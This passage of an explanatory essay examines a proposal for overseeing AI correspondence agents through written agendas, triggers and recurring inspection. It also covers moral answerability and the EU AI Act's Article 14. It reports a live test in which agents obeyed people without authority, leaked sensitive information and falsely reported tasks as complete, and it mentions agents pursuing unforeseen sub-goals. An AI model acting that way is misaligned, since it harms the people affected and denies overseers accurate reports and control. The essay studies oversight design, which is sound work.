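If the columnist had asked only for the latest version, without mentioning the column, the agent would have sent it. Nothing in the message would have set off a trigger, and the agent would have followed the agenda correctly, but a secretary who read the newspaper might have been suspicious.

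Triggers also take up the researcher's time. A difficult message takes longer than a routine one, say five minutes. If the agent returns two of the 40 items an hour to her, she spends 10 minutes on them. If a more cautious agent returns 12, they take up the whole hour again.

### Specification, action and inspection

The correction after the columnist's letter is part of a repeating cycle. In the specification phase, the researcher writes or revises the agenda, and the agent then acts under it. In the inspection phase, she compares the agent's actions with the agenda and looks for things she forgot to write down.

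Inspection checks the agent and can also improve the agenda. The researcher might realize from the pattern of refused students that she holds a commitment she never recorded. She may also find cases where the agenda didn't settle which reason was stronger, and affected people may object to a choice she had thought was fine. Baum and colleagues call the process a spiral because each round should produce a better agenda.

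The rounds have different lengths. The agent might raise one doubtful message during the day, and the researcher might review the day's work in the evening and look for patterns once a month. A new grant or job would call for a more thorough revision. This resembles staged control, in which people set points for pausing or withdrawing authority, but here they also revise the reasons behind those points.

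An obvious weakness is that an early draft may harm people. Baum and colleagues suggest testing drafts on simulated correspondence first. The researcher could replay last month's messages, without sending any replies, and count how many students the agent would have refused. This can't show how people would have reacted to the agent's replies, but it would have revealed this pattern without harming any students.

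The cycle requires three properties of the software. Articulability means the software can represent the agenda as reasons with exceptions. Inspectability means a person can compare the agent's work with the agenda, which would not be possible with a million separate explanations. Modifiability means a revision takes effect reliably and in time to be tested at the next inspection.

### Four ways to fail

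Baum and colleagues connect each kind of failure to a phase of the cycle and to whoever has to answer for it:

| Failure | Example | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | It doesn't mention supervision | The researcher |
| Translation: the software doesn't turn the agenda into something the agent can use | The settings accept only a list of forbidden recipients, so the exceptions disappear | The provider |
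| Compliance: the agent doesn't behave as the agenda requires | It sends a manuscript to a stranger despite a clear boundary | The provider |
| Inspection: nobody reads the agent's work against the agenda | The researcher skips the review, or the log is too confusing to use | The researcher in the first case, the provider in the second |

The scheme gives people a starting point after something goes wrong, but the categories are hard to tell apart from outside. If the agent forwards a manuscript to a stranger, the researcher can't easily tell whether the boundary never reached the agent or the agent ignored it. Baum and colleagues accept that either case may look like an ordinary malfunction with no clear fault. A vague boundary would add to the problem because the provider could blame the researcher's wording.

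The cache change would count mainly as a specification failure, because the team never said who controlled shared settings. But Baum and colleagues limit their account of responsibility to one person supervising one or more agents. It doesn't cover cases where several people share oversight, an institution supervises, or agents negotiate with each other. The web-page team and its helpers fall largely outside it, as many workplaces would.

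### Answering without being at fault

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm that nobody controlled or foresaw, so that nobody seems responsible. The researcher gave up control over individual messages when she delegated them, so Baum and colleagues ask instead whether her agenda protected what her role required her to protect, and whether her inspections matched the risks.

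They call her responsibility strict moral answerability. To be answerable is to owe someone an explanation, which isn't the same as deserving blame. If a student complains about the refused meetings, she might justify them by showing that the agenda was sound and the other appointments were urgent. She might instead offer an excuse, admitting that the agenda was wrong but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known. Blame is appropriate only if she can do neither.

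The student's claim to an answer doesn't depend on the technology. It survives even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed his request.

This answerability is strict because it applies even when the researcher did everything right. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harm they had an opportunity to respond to, and nobody has that opportunity with an unforeseeable event. Kiener, who co-wrote the proposal, replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The researcher had no chance to catch the particular message, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general, which she did by writing and revising the agenda.

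The reply works for familiar kinds of harm, such as leaks and neglected students. It is weaker when an agent invents a sub-goal that causes a kind of harm nobody had associated with correspondence. Baum and colleagues limit answerability to harms that her role required her to guard against, so whether she is answerable for the new kind of harm depends on how broadly people describe that role.

The provider may be answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues don't divide responsibility into shares, so the researcher and the provider each owe a full explanation. This leaves too many responsible parties instead of none, and somebody has to decide whom to ask first. It closes the gap in explanation, but the student may want his supervision or compensation more than an account of what happened. Baum and colleagues treat liability as a separate question.

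### Moral luck and the illusion of control

Moral luck is the problem that people seem more or less responsible because of things they couldn't control. For example, two researchers might write identical agendas, but only one might get a letter from a columnist. Baum and colleagues reply that answerability doesn't depend on how events turn out. Luck affects whether the unlucky researcher's explanation will be a justification, an excuse or an admission of fault, and excuses already allow for things she couldn't have anticipated. They say that the agenda redistributes luck rather than removing it. In practice, the agenda shifts most of the luck to the unlucky researcher, because nobody will ask the other one for an explanation.

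The objection about illusory control is more serious. Agendas, inspection records and revision histories look like oversight even if nobody reads them, and a company could produce all three to satisfy a regulator. Baum and colleagues admit that their demands do not prevent this, but argue that the demands make it easier to recognise, because a real agenda contains reasons and exceptions and a real inspection examines patterns. They add that the researcher remains answerable whatever paperwork exists.

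A regulator could check whether an agenda has been revised. If it hasn't changed after six months and thousands of messages, either it was remarkably good or nobody read it. Even revisions are easy to fake once companies know that regulators look for them.

Real inspection takes time, and Baum and colleagues want employers to treat that time as essential. The people affected also need recognised standing and the resources to complain. A student who depends on the researcher for a reference might not use his right to an answer.

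### Whether the proposal meets Article 14

Baum and colleagues match their three demands to points in Article 14. Assume that a university uses a version of the agent intended for selecting job applicants, so that the article applies:

| Point in Article 14(4) | Their match | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Inspectability | Well, if unexpected performance can include patterns over many actions |
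| (b) Automation bias | None | A gap |
| (c) Interpret the output | Articulability | Loosely; a clear agenda helps people judge an action but doesn't explain it |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse | Modifiability and the mechanisms that enforce the agenda | Partly; a revised agenda changes the next rejection letter, not the last one |
| (e) Intervene or stop | The same | Mostly through outside mechanisms such as tripwires |

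The gap at point (b) matters because an agenda may encourage over-reliance. Someone who has spent a day writing careful limits has good reason to feel that the agent is under control, and so may read its records less closely.

Article 14 also requires effective oversight while the system is in use. Baum and colleagues argue that an agenda written before the agent starts can count towards this, because specification and inspection recur throughout the agent's use. That reading is reasonable for a job that lasts months, but less convincing for a single irreversible action between two inspections, where only a trigger or a block would help. Baum and colleagues establish that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14, but points (d) and (e) still depend on people or software being able to stop the agent or its actions.

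It is also unclear who would be responsible for the agenda. Article 14 addresses providers, while Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people. Baum and colleagues expect deployers to write the agenda and providers to make it workable. But a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take on a provider's duties. A university would want to know before writing an agenda whether doing so could count as such a modification, which is still an open question.

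In a live test by Shapira and colleagues, agents followed instructions from people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and reported that tasks were complete when they weren't. Baum and colleagues argue that organisations should postpone high-risk uses if current systems can't meet the three demands. They don't claim that going ahead would necessarily break the law, since the oversight the Act requires depends on the case. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a narrower group, arguing that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

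### Limits that the agent has to interpret

Software outside the agent could check two of the draft agenda's four triggers by counting. If someone has labelled the files and the students, it can detect when a fourth manuscript is about to go out or when the same student is about to get a second refusal. The other two triggers depend on what a message means, so the agent itself has to recognise a new purpose or a conflict between two entries before it can hand anything back.

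Baum and colleagues cite evidence that this is difficult. Kilov and colleagues found in 2025 that language models did well on neatly packaged ethical problems but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details from a noisy context. An inbox is a noisy context too. Newer models may do better, but the researcher needs to know how well her own agent handles her own mail.

Blocking access avoids some of the interpretation. Nannini and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's privileges outside the model, and advise providers to first make a complete inventory of its external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The web-page agent's inventory could have listed the cache even though nobody predicted the sub-goal. The researcher's mail server could hold every unpublished manuscript until she releases it, but it wouldn't detect a summary of the main result in a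 friendly reply from the agent.

For limits of that kind, the researcher can test the agent's judgment with planted messages. She could ask colleagues to send 20 requests that should set off a trigger, worded in different ways and spread over a month, and count how many the agent refers to her. If it refers 14, it is missing some of her limits. She could not have learned this from its ordinary log, which would have recorded the other six as routine.
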